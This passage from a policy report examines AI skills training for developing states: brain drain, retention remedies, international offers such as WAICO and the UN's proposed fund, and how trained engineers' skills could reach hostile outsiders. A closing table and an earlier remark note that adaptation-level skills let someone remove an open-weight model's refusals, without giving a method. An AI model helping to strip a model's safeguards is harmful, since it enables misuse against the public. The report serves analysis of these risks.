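The 2026 edition neither repeats nor overturns the finding. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving broader questions to bodies such as the UN panel, and dropped the section on the research divide. Two passages come close to the subject. In one, they report that studies of retraining programmes show mixed results, but those programmes are for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and their success in finding other work is little evidence of whether a country can build models.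 In the other, they write that open-weight models let people with fewer resources study and adapt systems they could never afford to build. This suggests that training in adapting models is more likely to help than training in frontier work, though the passage doesn't measure the effect of either. As of February 2026, the series had produced no new evidence on the question raised a year earlier.

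### Why training fails alone

AI skills have at least three complements, meaning inputs that make those skills more valuable: compute, data and employers. If a country has 100 engineers who can train models but compute for only 20, roughly 80 will have to do something else, and training another 100 engineers will not produce more models.

Compute is the most obvious constraint. The 2025 safety report put the price of a leading AI chip at $20,000 to $30,000 in late 2024, so the eight chips in a typical server would have cost $160,000 to $240,000, excluding electricity and maintenance staff. Renting is cheaper for occasional work, which is one reason adapting models is more realistic than training them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which examines AI development outside the rich countries, finds that universities there have added AI courses but that many lack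 advanced computers. It also lists up-to-date curricula and specialised teachers among the shortages, so some students may not learn the skills.

Data can be just as scarce. An engineer who can fine-tune a speech model still needs recordings of the language, and somebody has to collect, transcribe and check them. According to Xinhua, the UN panel thinks data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment, since the same recordings can serve a hospital, a court and a radio station. A data set also stays useful if the engineer who first worked on it emigrates.

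For training to lead to services, employers have to put the skills to use. A hospital, for example, has to create a post for someone who can test AI systems, give that person access to records and let them stop a purchase. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a similar point when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report in July 2026, saying that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

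Building the infrastructure first may not work either. The 2025 safety report says it is unclear whether new computing infrastructure would attract talent or sit unused because nobody had the skills to run it. A cautious government could expand computing and skills together in small steps, for example by renting compute for one ministry's project and training the people who will work on it. This would avoid a large investment in either one, but it would take the government longer to build any capacity of its own.

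### The thousand trainees

Trained people can also leave. In an example with invented numbers, a state spends $20,000 per person to train 1,000 people to adapt and build models. Some of them stay or return, and half of those find work with adequate compute and data.

| | 20% stay | 60% stay |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who stay or return | 200 | 600 |
| People with adequate compute and data | 100 | 300 |
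| Training cost per person in such work | $200,000 | about $67,000 |

Both programmes could announce that they had trained 1,000 people. UNIN's summary of the panel's brief makes the general point that training numbers are an incomplete measure. In the example, even if every trainee who stayed found a suitable job, the programme with the lower retention rate would produce only 200 working specialists, compared with 300 for the other. But the retention rate and the rate of suitable employment are connected, because people are more likely to stay if they can find interesting work. Spending money on compute might therefore raise both.

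The example leaves out some benefits. A trainee who stays but has no AI chips can still test products or advise a ministry, and one who leaves may send money home or work with former colleagues from abroad. It also leaves out remote work for foreign employers. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose 24 percent after ChatGPT's release. Someone in Lusaka who writes code for a client in London counts as retained and pays taxes in Zambia, but may do nothing for Zambian hospitals. To measure whether it is working, a programme should therefore record who its graduates work for as well as where they live.

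### Who stays and who leaves

The most widely cited warning comes from India. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that about one-fifth of leading AI researchers with Indian undergraduate degrees stayed to work in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* limits the study to top-tier researchers, the people whom foreign companies most want to hire. The 2019 sample consisted of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Most Indian engineers who can fine-tune a model have never published at NeurIPS, and they are probably much more likely to stay.

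Leading researchers have become less mobile overall. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, reports that 42 percent of them were working in a foreign country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

China accounts for much of the recent change in where top AI researchers work. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that China's share of these researchers rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. Their combined share rose slightly, from 73.5 to 74.8 percent, so all other countries together had about a quarter in both years. China shows that a country can reverse a brain drain, but its success hasn't spread elite researchers more evenly across countries. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that the rest of Asia is gaining ground while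 Europe falters, so wealth does not guarantee that a region will keep its researchers.

Reports from India in 2026 disagree about whether the country's brain drain is easing. CNA's *India’s brain drain easing?* (2026) describes more technology workers coming home from the United States, partly because of uncertainty over immigration and partly because of new opportunities in India. Bhattacharya's *For Indians, Silicon Valley's lure is fading* (2026) also finds elite workers who want to return. But Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article published in November, concludes that India is still failing to keep its best AI scientists. Both could be true, since technology workers are a much larger group than leading scientists. Some of the returns may also be temporary, because people who come home over American visa policy could leave again when it changes. Industry experts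 told CNA that India still lags in pay, research funding and cutting-edge work.

African programmes report better retention. Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which offers a master's degree in machine learning, say that most of their graduates remain in Africa. This suggests that training people closer to home helps, but the comparison with India is loose. The African figures cover whole graduating classes and come from the schools themselves, which may lose touch with some graduates who leave. They also count anyone who stays on the continent, so a graduate from Malawi who takes a job in Nairobi counts as retained even though Malawi has lost an engineer to Kenya.

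### When emigration adds skills at home

Economists have argued since the 1990s that the chance to emigrate can leave a country with more skilled people, even after some of them leave. A student deciding whether to study AI compares the cost with the wage they expect afterwards. If the home wage is *w*, the foreign wage is *W* and the chance of emigrating is *p*, the expected wage is (1 − *p*)*w* + *pW*. When *W* is much larger than *w*, even a small chance of emigrating makes studying AI more attractive. More people enrol, and most of those who hope to emigrate end up staying.

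The country gains skilled people only if enrolment grows enough to make up for the graduates who leave. If a share *p* of graduates leaves, the number trained must rise by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *p*). Training must therefore grow by more than a quarter if 20 percent leave, and more than fivefold if 80 percent leave, as in the worse case of the illustrative example.

*Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2024) found that when the United States changed its visa rules for nurses, the Philippines licensed nine additional nurses for each one who emigrated, though a smaller proportion of candidates passed the licensing exam. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales) describes a closer parallel to AI. Indian students learned computer science in the hope of getting American jobs. Because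 the United States capped visas, many graduates stayed in India and helped build a software industry that eventually exported more than America's.

Other countries lose when educated people emigrate. Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008), in *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries*, compared 127 countries and found that better prospects of emigrating encouraged education. But more countries lost than gained overall, and the losses tended to be larger than the gains. The countries that gained generally had low emigration rates and started with few educated people.

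Much depends on whether the supply of teaching can grow. Nursing schools in the Philippines expanded to meet demand, but a scholarship scheme with 1,000 places can't grow in the same way, so each person who leaves is a loss unless rejected applicants learned something useful while preparing to apply. Online courses and AI tutors may make supply more flexible at lower skill levels, but they can't quickly provide more doctoral supervisors. The argument is therefore strongest for basic programming and adaptation, and weakest for the advanced researchers whom governments most fear losing.

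### Ways to keep trained people

Return obligations are the most direct remedy. A government can pay for a degree abroad on condition that the student comes home for several years or repays the money, and the host country can refuse to extend the visa. These rules bring more people home but can waste what they learned. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, compared foreign scientists whose visas required them to leave the United States after their doctorates with similar scientists who could stay. Being outside the United States greatly reduced the research output of scientists from poor countries, but not of those from rich ones. The obligation seems to have sent some scientists back to places where they could do little research. Return obligations may also deter good applicants, who can often find a scholarship without conditions.

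A job offer works differently, because it gives the person something to return to. Malaysia offers tax breaks and other benefits to skilled citizens who come home. Del Carpio and colleagues (2016), in *Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives*, compared applicants who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed. Approval raised the probability of return by 40 percent among applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia, but had no significant effect on the others. This suggests that a ministry should create AI posts before it sends people abroad, and perhaps let trainees work on the ministry's own data while they are away.

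Research funds can make those posts more productive. China's Young Thousand Talents programme offered young scientists abroad generous support if they returned. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful in Recruiting and Nurturing Top-Caliber Scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) found that the programme attracted very good researchers, though generally not the very best. The returnees went on to publish more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly as leaders of research groups, because they had more funding and larger teams. Few lagging states can spend on that scale, but a smaller fund for shared compute and local data would at least help researchers who had never left.

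Most lagging states would probably do best to start with jobs and shared equipment, and to use return obligations only when a suitable job is waiting. Job offers and research funds address both steps in the example, because they give people a reason to stay and the means to do the work. An obligation alone affects only the first step. None of these remedies will keep everyone a frontier company wants to hire, since few governments can match its pay. But someone who tests medical software for a health ministry doesn't need to be among the world's best AI researchers, and may never get an offer from one of these companies.

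## Training programmes and agreements now in place

A lagging state that wants foreign help with AI skills can choose among several offers. China leads a new international organisation and has separately promised thousands of training places. The United Nations offers open courses and plans a much larger fund, while the United States mostly attaches training to sales of American technology. Several of these offers are only months old, and their sponsors have announced few of the terms.

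### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (TNW, 2026) also names Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, Venezuela and ten African countries. China is probably the only signatory with developers of frontier models, so it would have to do most of the advanced teaching.

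Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the number of signatories to 37. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Cao and Sun's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

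A treaty like this usually binds a signatory only after that state ratifies or accepts it. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first member to do so. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The Chinese ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that China was still working to get the organisation running.

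WAICO's official purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's first signatories belong, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

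*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) lists three areas of work planned for WAICO. The first is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. WAICO would also match countries that need AI products or skills with countries that can supply them, and support the UN's work on AI governance.

The official announcements of the signing and of China's ratification did not include the agreement's text. The ratification decision, as printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence. Sun and Zhou report that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. The membership provisions could include rules on leaving, but the official summaries mention no clause on withdrawal, technology transfer or misuse.

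Sun and Zhou also report that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with anyone else and that joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. Members of a typical arms-control treaty, by contrast, accept limits on their conduct in return for benefits. On the terms announced so far, a WAICO member could receive training without promising anything specific about how it will use the skills.

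This matters more because WAICO's membership is so open. UN sanctions have restricted some technical teaching of Iranians, and civil war broke out in Sudan in 2023. If WAICO runs courses for all its members, engineers and officials from Iran and Sudan could presumably attend. A course on using AI in hospitals would raise few concerns, but joint research could teach them considerably more.

### China's 5,000 places

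The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 opportunities for AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). The promise is separate from WAICO and covers developing countries in general. China can keep it whether or not other states ratify the treaty, and can change it without their consent.

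News outlets disagree about what Xi promised. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes 5,000 research projects, plus training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres. Xinhua, the more reliable source for a speech by China's president, describes 5,000 seats in courses and seminars, which would be far less expensive than 5,000 funded research projects.

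Xi's promise of 5,000 training places over five years comes to 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so an even split would give each fewer than eight places a year. Eight places could be valuable to a small country if each were a year of work alongside people who test models. They would be much less valuable if most were three-day seminars, which the promise also allows.

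### The United Nations

The UN's work on AI training rests on resolutions that encourage but do not oblige states to help one another. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, proposed by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity building without a vote. That September, member states agreed the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to fund such work.

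In a July 2025 report, the United Nations Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go mainly to countries in the lowest of the UN's five tiers of AI maturity, and should move a group of them up one tier within two to four years. Training at this stage would teach people to use and adapt existing models.

Governments and charities would provide most of the money, and all contributions would be voluntary. The Secretary-General also suggested that large technology platforms give between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. Transactions on that scale are conceivable, but a company could stop contributing whenever its profits fell.

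Some of the proposed grants would follow the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Another option is debt relief, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt if the country spends an equal amount on AI capacity. The conditions might include training a set number of AI professionals by a deadline. That target is easy to check, but it would also count graduates who emigrate. Counting those who still work in the country three years later would be harder but probably more useful.

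The report also covers in-kind donations, in which companies would provide computing or training at cost, or below the market price, "in exchange" for access to emerging markets and their talent pools. Recipients would have to request the help, which would have to fit their national strategies and certain shared commitments. The Secretary-General proposed no limit on passing the skills to others.

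An earlier UN advisory body recommended a network through which training centres could share expertise and equipment. The Secretary-General took up the idea by inviting states to set up centres for exchange and cooperation and to link them voluntarily to UN support. This arrangement costs the UN little but gives each host government a lot of control over what its centre teaches and whom it admits.

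The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs the AI Skills Coalition, an open platform with 50 partners that offers courses to the public. Germany's development agency runs a five-module course that teaches officials from other countries to write purchasing guidelines and assess the effects of algorithms. The United Nations reports that more than 87 percent of these trainees put a national AI strategy into practice within 18 months of finishing. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway, since governments about to adopt a strategy have good reason to send someone on the course.

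The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum and provides no training. Delegates discussed the early findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI and heard competing views of what poorer countries need. According to TNW, American officials argued that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented China's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

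### The United States

The main American offer is a sales programme, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of "full-stack" American AI (chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications) for particular countries or regions. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, investment and technical assistance.

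The order sets no target for how many people to train, but buyers will still learn something, because somebody in the buying country has to run the data centre and fit the models to local tasks. What they learn will depend on the contract. If the supplier runs everything itself, local staff may get little more than access to the system. If it trains local operators, some of them could reach the second level of the skill ladder, adapting models.

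In February 2026 the Peace Corps, the American government's overseas volunteer agency, announced a Tech Corps to help partner countries use American AI. A volunteer who spends a year in a clinic or farming office can pass on tacit knowledge that an online course can't, though mostly about using AI systems rather than building them.

The exports programme also differs from the other offers in its restrictions. Packages must comply with American export controls and with rules on who may use the technology. These rules give the government some control over where equipment and restricted technology go next, but much less over an engineer who has learned general methods from the supplier's staff and then changes jobs.

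### A regional scheme for African officials

In September 2026 the African Development Bank launched free AI courses with Google, the training company Apolitical and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development. The UN Development Programme runs the hub with Italy's industry ministry. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026), a press release from the bank, lists courses on AI basics for public servants, leadership and using AI in procurement. Stanford University's online school and the Italian business school SDA Bocconi developed the courses, which officials take at their own pace. Anyone in government in the bank's African member countries can enrol if their work involves AI in public services, digital infrastructure, partnerships with companies or innovation.

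These self-paced courses can reach far more officials than residential ones, but they mostly stop at the first level of the skill ladder. As chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2025, South Africa proposed a more ambitious project, five AI innovation centres across Africa that would support work in farming, health and education (Yao, 2026, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*). Such centres could give engineers a place to practise, which online courses don't.

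### The offers compared

In the table, "unspecified" means the sponsors' announcements give no figure or rule. The skill levels are estimates based on the kind of teaching each sponsor describes.

| Scheme and provider | Learners | Skill levels | Places | Money | Conditions | Limits on onward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO; members, probably led by China | Probably people from member states | Unspecified; joint research could reach 3–4 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Membership | None mentioned in official summaries |
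| China's 2026 pledge | People from developing countries | Probably 1–2 | 5,000 over five years | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Global Fund for AI; proposed by the UN Secretary-General | Mainly the least prepared countries | 1–2 | No target | $1–3 billion at first | Spending plan; some payments tied to results | None proposed |
| AI Skills Coalition; International Telecommunication Union and partners | General public | Mostly 1 | Open platform | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
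| American AI Exports Program; US government and companies | Staff of foreign buyers | Mostly 1–2 | No target | Federal loans, guarantees and investment | Purchase of an American package | Export controls and end-user rules |
| African Development Bank courses, with Google and others | Serving African officials | 1 | Unspecified | Free to learners | A public job that involves AI | Unspecified |

The lack of limits on onward transfer makes sense for most of these courses, because an official who learns to question a chatbot's answers should teach as many colleagues as possible. The case for limits is stronger at the second level, where people learn skills that also help to remove a model's safeguards, and at the higher levels that WAICO's joint research might reach. A sponsor could leave its basic courses open and attach conditions only to advanced placements, but none of these schemes appears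 to make this distinction.

None of these programmes or agreements promises to teach frontier model training. The American programme sells access to frontier systems, and China shares open models, but neither government has offered to show foreign engineers how its companies do their largest training runs. The current offers would mostly make people better at using and adapting technology that the leading states still build.

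### Influence and market share

Critics suspect that the providers want customers and allies. According to TNW, analysts describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the EU's AI Act and the G7. An Asian diplomat said China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity building, and that it presents itself as the voice of countries falling behind in AI.

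China responds that these countries asked for help and deserve a say. Xi called WAICO a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table." Chinese officials can also point out that WAICO members may work with whomever they like.

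Yao, who works at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, argues that good cooperation should go beyond selling equipment, giving access to platforms or running short courses, and should help developing countries build lasting abilities of their own without creating new dependence. This is a sensible standard, but China's own pledge may not meet it if most of the 5,000 places turn out to be short seminars.

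Yao presents Malaysia as a success for technological independence. A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. A national laboratory for training AI talent has adapted open models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Malaysia can keep running the models it has downloaded even if relations with China worsen. But the chips will eventually need replacing, and switching to another supplier could be expensive. The equipment therefore probably gives China more lasting influence in Malaysia than the training does.

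Technical standards may matter too. If WAICO helps its members agree on standards that Chinese products already meet, Chinese companies will have an advantage in their markets even if every training course is neutral.

The American government is more open about its commercial and strategic aims. Trump's order describes the exports programme as a way to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. A buyer that switches from a Chinese supplier to an American one still depends on a foreign supplier, though it may get better systems and stronger security, as the programme's supporters would argue.

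The UN's plans are open to a similar criticism, since the Secretary-General proposed trading cheap services for access to markets and talent. He responds that building AI capacity is an investment in shared prosperity, not charity. The proposed fund would also have an advisory group that includes small donors and civil society, partly to stop commercial interests from dominating it. The group would review investment decisions, but a company that donates computing or a course would still shape what people learn. Google's part in the African courses raises the same concern, because Google sells AI to governments and also helps teach officials about it. Universities developed the courses, which reduces the risk of bias but may not remove it.

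A course offered for commercial reasons can still teach useful skills. A nurse who learns to catch a chatbot's mistakes on a Google system can catch many of the same mistakes on a Chinese one. Before accepting an offer, a ministry can ask whether trainees will practise on more than one company's models and whether they can take their code and data home.

Governments can accept offers from several providers at once. Tanzania and Togo, for example, have signed the WAICO agreement, and their officials can also take the African Development Bank's courses. Competition among providers gives even small states some bargaining power, which they could use to ask for year-long placements instead of seminars.

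## How skills reach people and states outside an agreement

If a group of states agrees to train one another's engineers and keep the more dangerous skills among themselves, those skills could still reach outsiders by five routes. An outsider could hire a graduate, or a graduate could teach outsiders without changing jobs. A member government could move its civilian engineers to military projects, or it could leave the agreement and keep its trained people. Finally, contacts made during training could spread skills, mainly by making the other four routes easier.

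AI training agreements are too new to have a record of leaks. The documented leaks come from companies and weapons science, where employers usually had stronger reasons to guard their knowledge than a training programme would.

### The engineers who left ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to print the most advanced chips, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. But according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory by early 2025. The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had extensive knowledge but fewer professional ties to restrain them. China's wider campaign to recruit chip experts offered signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). One recruit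 to the laboratory was given an identity card in a false name and recognised former colleagues there who were also using aliases.

People with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits Collins's finding that nobody managed to build the lasers from papers alone. The laboratory also employs about 100 recent graduates to take apart and reassemble components, and a camera films each desk. The footage could help teach recruits after the veterans have gone.

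The veterans could not bring ASML's suppliers with them. The prototype produced EUV light but had still made no working chips by August 2026, when James (2026) reviewed China's progress in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Reuters' sources mainly blamed the optics, because researchers had struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, point out that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

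Forecasts of when China will catch up vary. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for working chips, while Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale EUV machines in the late 2030s. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within ten years. The forecasts differ partly because they concern different goals, and making a few chips with a prototype is much easier than making millions in a factory. China has made more progress with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. It began producing its own advanced version in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But James puts Chinese output of lithography machines at five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

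ASML says it can't control where former employees work. They remain bound by confidentiality clauses, but these are hard to enforce abroad, and European privacy law limits how much the company can track them. The organizers of an international training agreement would probably know even less about its graduates, because the graduates would never have been their employees.

### Stolen files are not skills

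In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. Reuters does not connect that case with the Shenzhen laboratory. The two need different remedies because a company can record who copies a file but not what an engineer remembers.

In the best-known AI case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer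 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing.

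This case is weak evidence against teaching foreign engineers, because Ding was an employee with access to Google's network, and a limit on training courses would not have stopped him. It is also unclear whether the files would have been enough on their own. Collins's laser builders had circuit diagrams and still failed, so a company with Google's documents might have needed several of Google's engineers to make sense of them.

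In practice, one person can take both skills and stolen material. A. Q. Khan, who went on to lead Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs as well as experience. In training programmes, the risk of theft is greatest during secondments, because a visiting engineer may need an account on the host's network to do useful work. The host can reduce this risk by limiting what the account can access, but the engineer will then learn less.

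### Routes that need no emigration

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would move to hostile states. By 2000, institutes in former Soviet states were passing on some of the scientists' knowledge by teaching foreign specialists about weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. Parrish and Robinson (2000) call this "brain drain through training". In July 1998 Russia's government closed a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, citing national security.

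The teachers had stayed in St Petersburg, so a programme that measured only retention would have counted all of them as successes. Similar teaching in AI could be even harder to notice, because a graduate in Nairobi can teach a team in another country over video calls in the evenings.

Diversion can happen without anyone teaching a foreigner or changing employer. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, mention a network of Soviet "anti-plague" institutes that did both public health research and biological weapons research. The two kinds of research share much of the same microbiology. AI skills are at least as flexible. An engineer who has adapted a vision model to find diseased crops in drone footage could adapt it to find vehicles. A government may sincerely ask for agricultural training, then decide to put the skills to military use after a border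 war. Civilian nuclear programmes provide much more evidence on this kind of diversion than AI does.

Withdrawal is the simplest route because a state only has to leave the agreement. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept its scientists. A state that left an AI agreement would lose future courses, but it could choose when to leave, and a calculating government would do so just after its engineers had finished the most valuable placement.

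Contacts are harder to classify because training abroad is partly meant to create them. A recruiter can ask one former trainee who else on the course was good, or who was unhappy at work. Two ASML employees of Chinese nationality told Reuters that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that helps coordinate the EUV project, had been approaching them since at least 2020. Former trainees can also help each other over the phone, as the laser builders did, and the person answering a technical question may not know who the caller now works for. But the same contacts can provide a warning, because former classmates are often the first to hear that someone has taken a strange job.

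### Would trained people work for a hostile state?

Recruiters need people who are willing to come, and the best evidence on that willingness is from Russia, where state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, found that one-fifth of the scientists they surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state, with North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq given as examples.

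Western governments had been giving grants to Russian scientists, partly to keep them at home. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, 12 percent of scientists with Western grants were willing to move to one of the four countries, compared with 25 percent of those without. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing to move as the rest. A conference paper with the same title adds that grants from Russian sources did not reduce willingness to move.

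Interviewers for the survey questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists between November 2002 and January 2003, and only 7.4 percent of the people they contacted refused. All 602 worked at "open" institutes, which had never been closed weapons sites. The survey could have missed scientists who had already gone to one of the four countries, because interviewers had to replace 130 people in the original sample who were working abroad or far away. The US State Department helped to fund one of the largest grant programmes and paid for the survey to find out whether that programme worked, though Gerber and Ball say its officials never pressed them to shape the results.

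The grants also may not have caused the difference. Scientists competed for them, and the winners may have had better careers in Russia and less reason to leave. But scientists also competed for Russian grants, which made no such difference, so winning a competition is probably not the whole explanation. Russian grants were relatively small and did not bring foreign colleagues, so either the money or the colleagues could have mattered.

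Nobody kept a good count of how many of the scientists willing to leave actually did. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. One former institute director, Igor Domaradskij, wrote that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. Individual cases are often disputed. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with weapons.

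The Western programme was fairly cheap. Gerber and Ball report that by the end of 2007 it had funded projects worth $785.2 million with 69,218 participants, or about $11,300 each. A grant of that size would not tempt an engineer whom OpenAI wanted to hire, but someone in Lusaka who can fine-tune models and has no job that uses the skill might well take it instead of listening to a recruiter.

### How many people would leave?

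Two sums with invented numbers show how a small leak grows. Suppose an agreement trains 1,000 people, and each year 0.5 percent of those who remain go to work for outside actors. After ten years the number who have left is

1,000 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰) ≈ 49.

The programme would have kept 95 percent of its graduates away from outsiders for a decade, which most organisers would call a success. How much the other 49 matter depends on where they go, because one engineer working alone can do much less than a team.

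Suppose, then, that an outsider needs five of these people, and that each outsider attracts two on average. If people decide independently, the number who join a particular outsider roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting uncommon, unconnected events. The chance of five or more is

1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) ≈ 5 percent.

This low figure is the chance that one particular outsider gathers a team of five. If 49 people are spread among about 24 outsiders, an average of two each, the chance that at least one outsider gathers such a team is about 73 percent. The higher figure is the right one for an agreement meant to prevent any dangerous team from forming, rather than a team in one particular rival state or group.

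The result also depends heavily on the average number of people each outsider attracts. If that average is one instead of two, an outsider's chance of gathering five people falls to about 0.4 percent, while an average of four raises it to 37 percent. Even modest efforts to keep people in good jobs could therefore prevent a large share of the dangerous teams from forming.

The assumption of independence fails in the cases that matter most. ASML's veterans, for example, did not end up together in Shenzhen by chance. A recruiter who needs five people with complementary skills will keep raising the offer until five accept. The average is then of little use, and it is better to ask whether any of the 1,000 would accept a very good offer.

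### What a trained outsider still lacks

The risk depends on how many people leave, what they can do when they arrive, and whether the outsider could have learned the same things without them. The table gives rough judgments for five aims, using the levels of the skill ladder.

| Outsider's aim | Lowest skill level | What else the outsider needs | What is already freely available |
|---|---|---|---|
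| Write fraudulent messages or imitate a voice | 1 | Very little | The tools, often with instructions |
| Remove an open-weight model's refusals | 2 | Modest rented compute | Guides to fine-tuning; models that other people have already altered |
| Adapt a vision model for military use | 2, and 3 to test it | Military images, sensors and weapons | Open vision models and courses |
| Train a small model on specialised data, such as biological data | 4 | Chips, the data, and a laboratory to use the results | Papers and code, with few of the failures |
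| Build a rival to the best frontier models | 5, in a large team | Data centres that cost billions, and many more engineers | Partial recipes |

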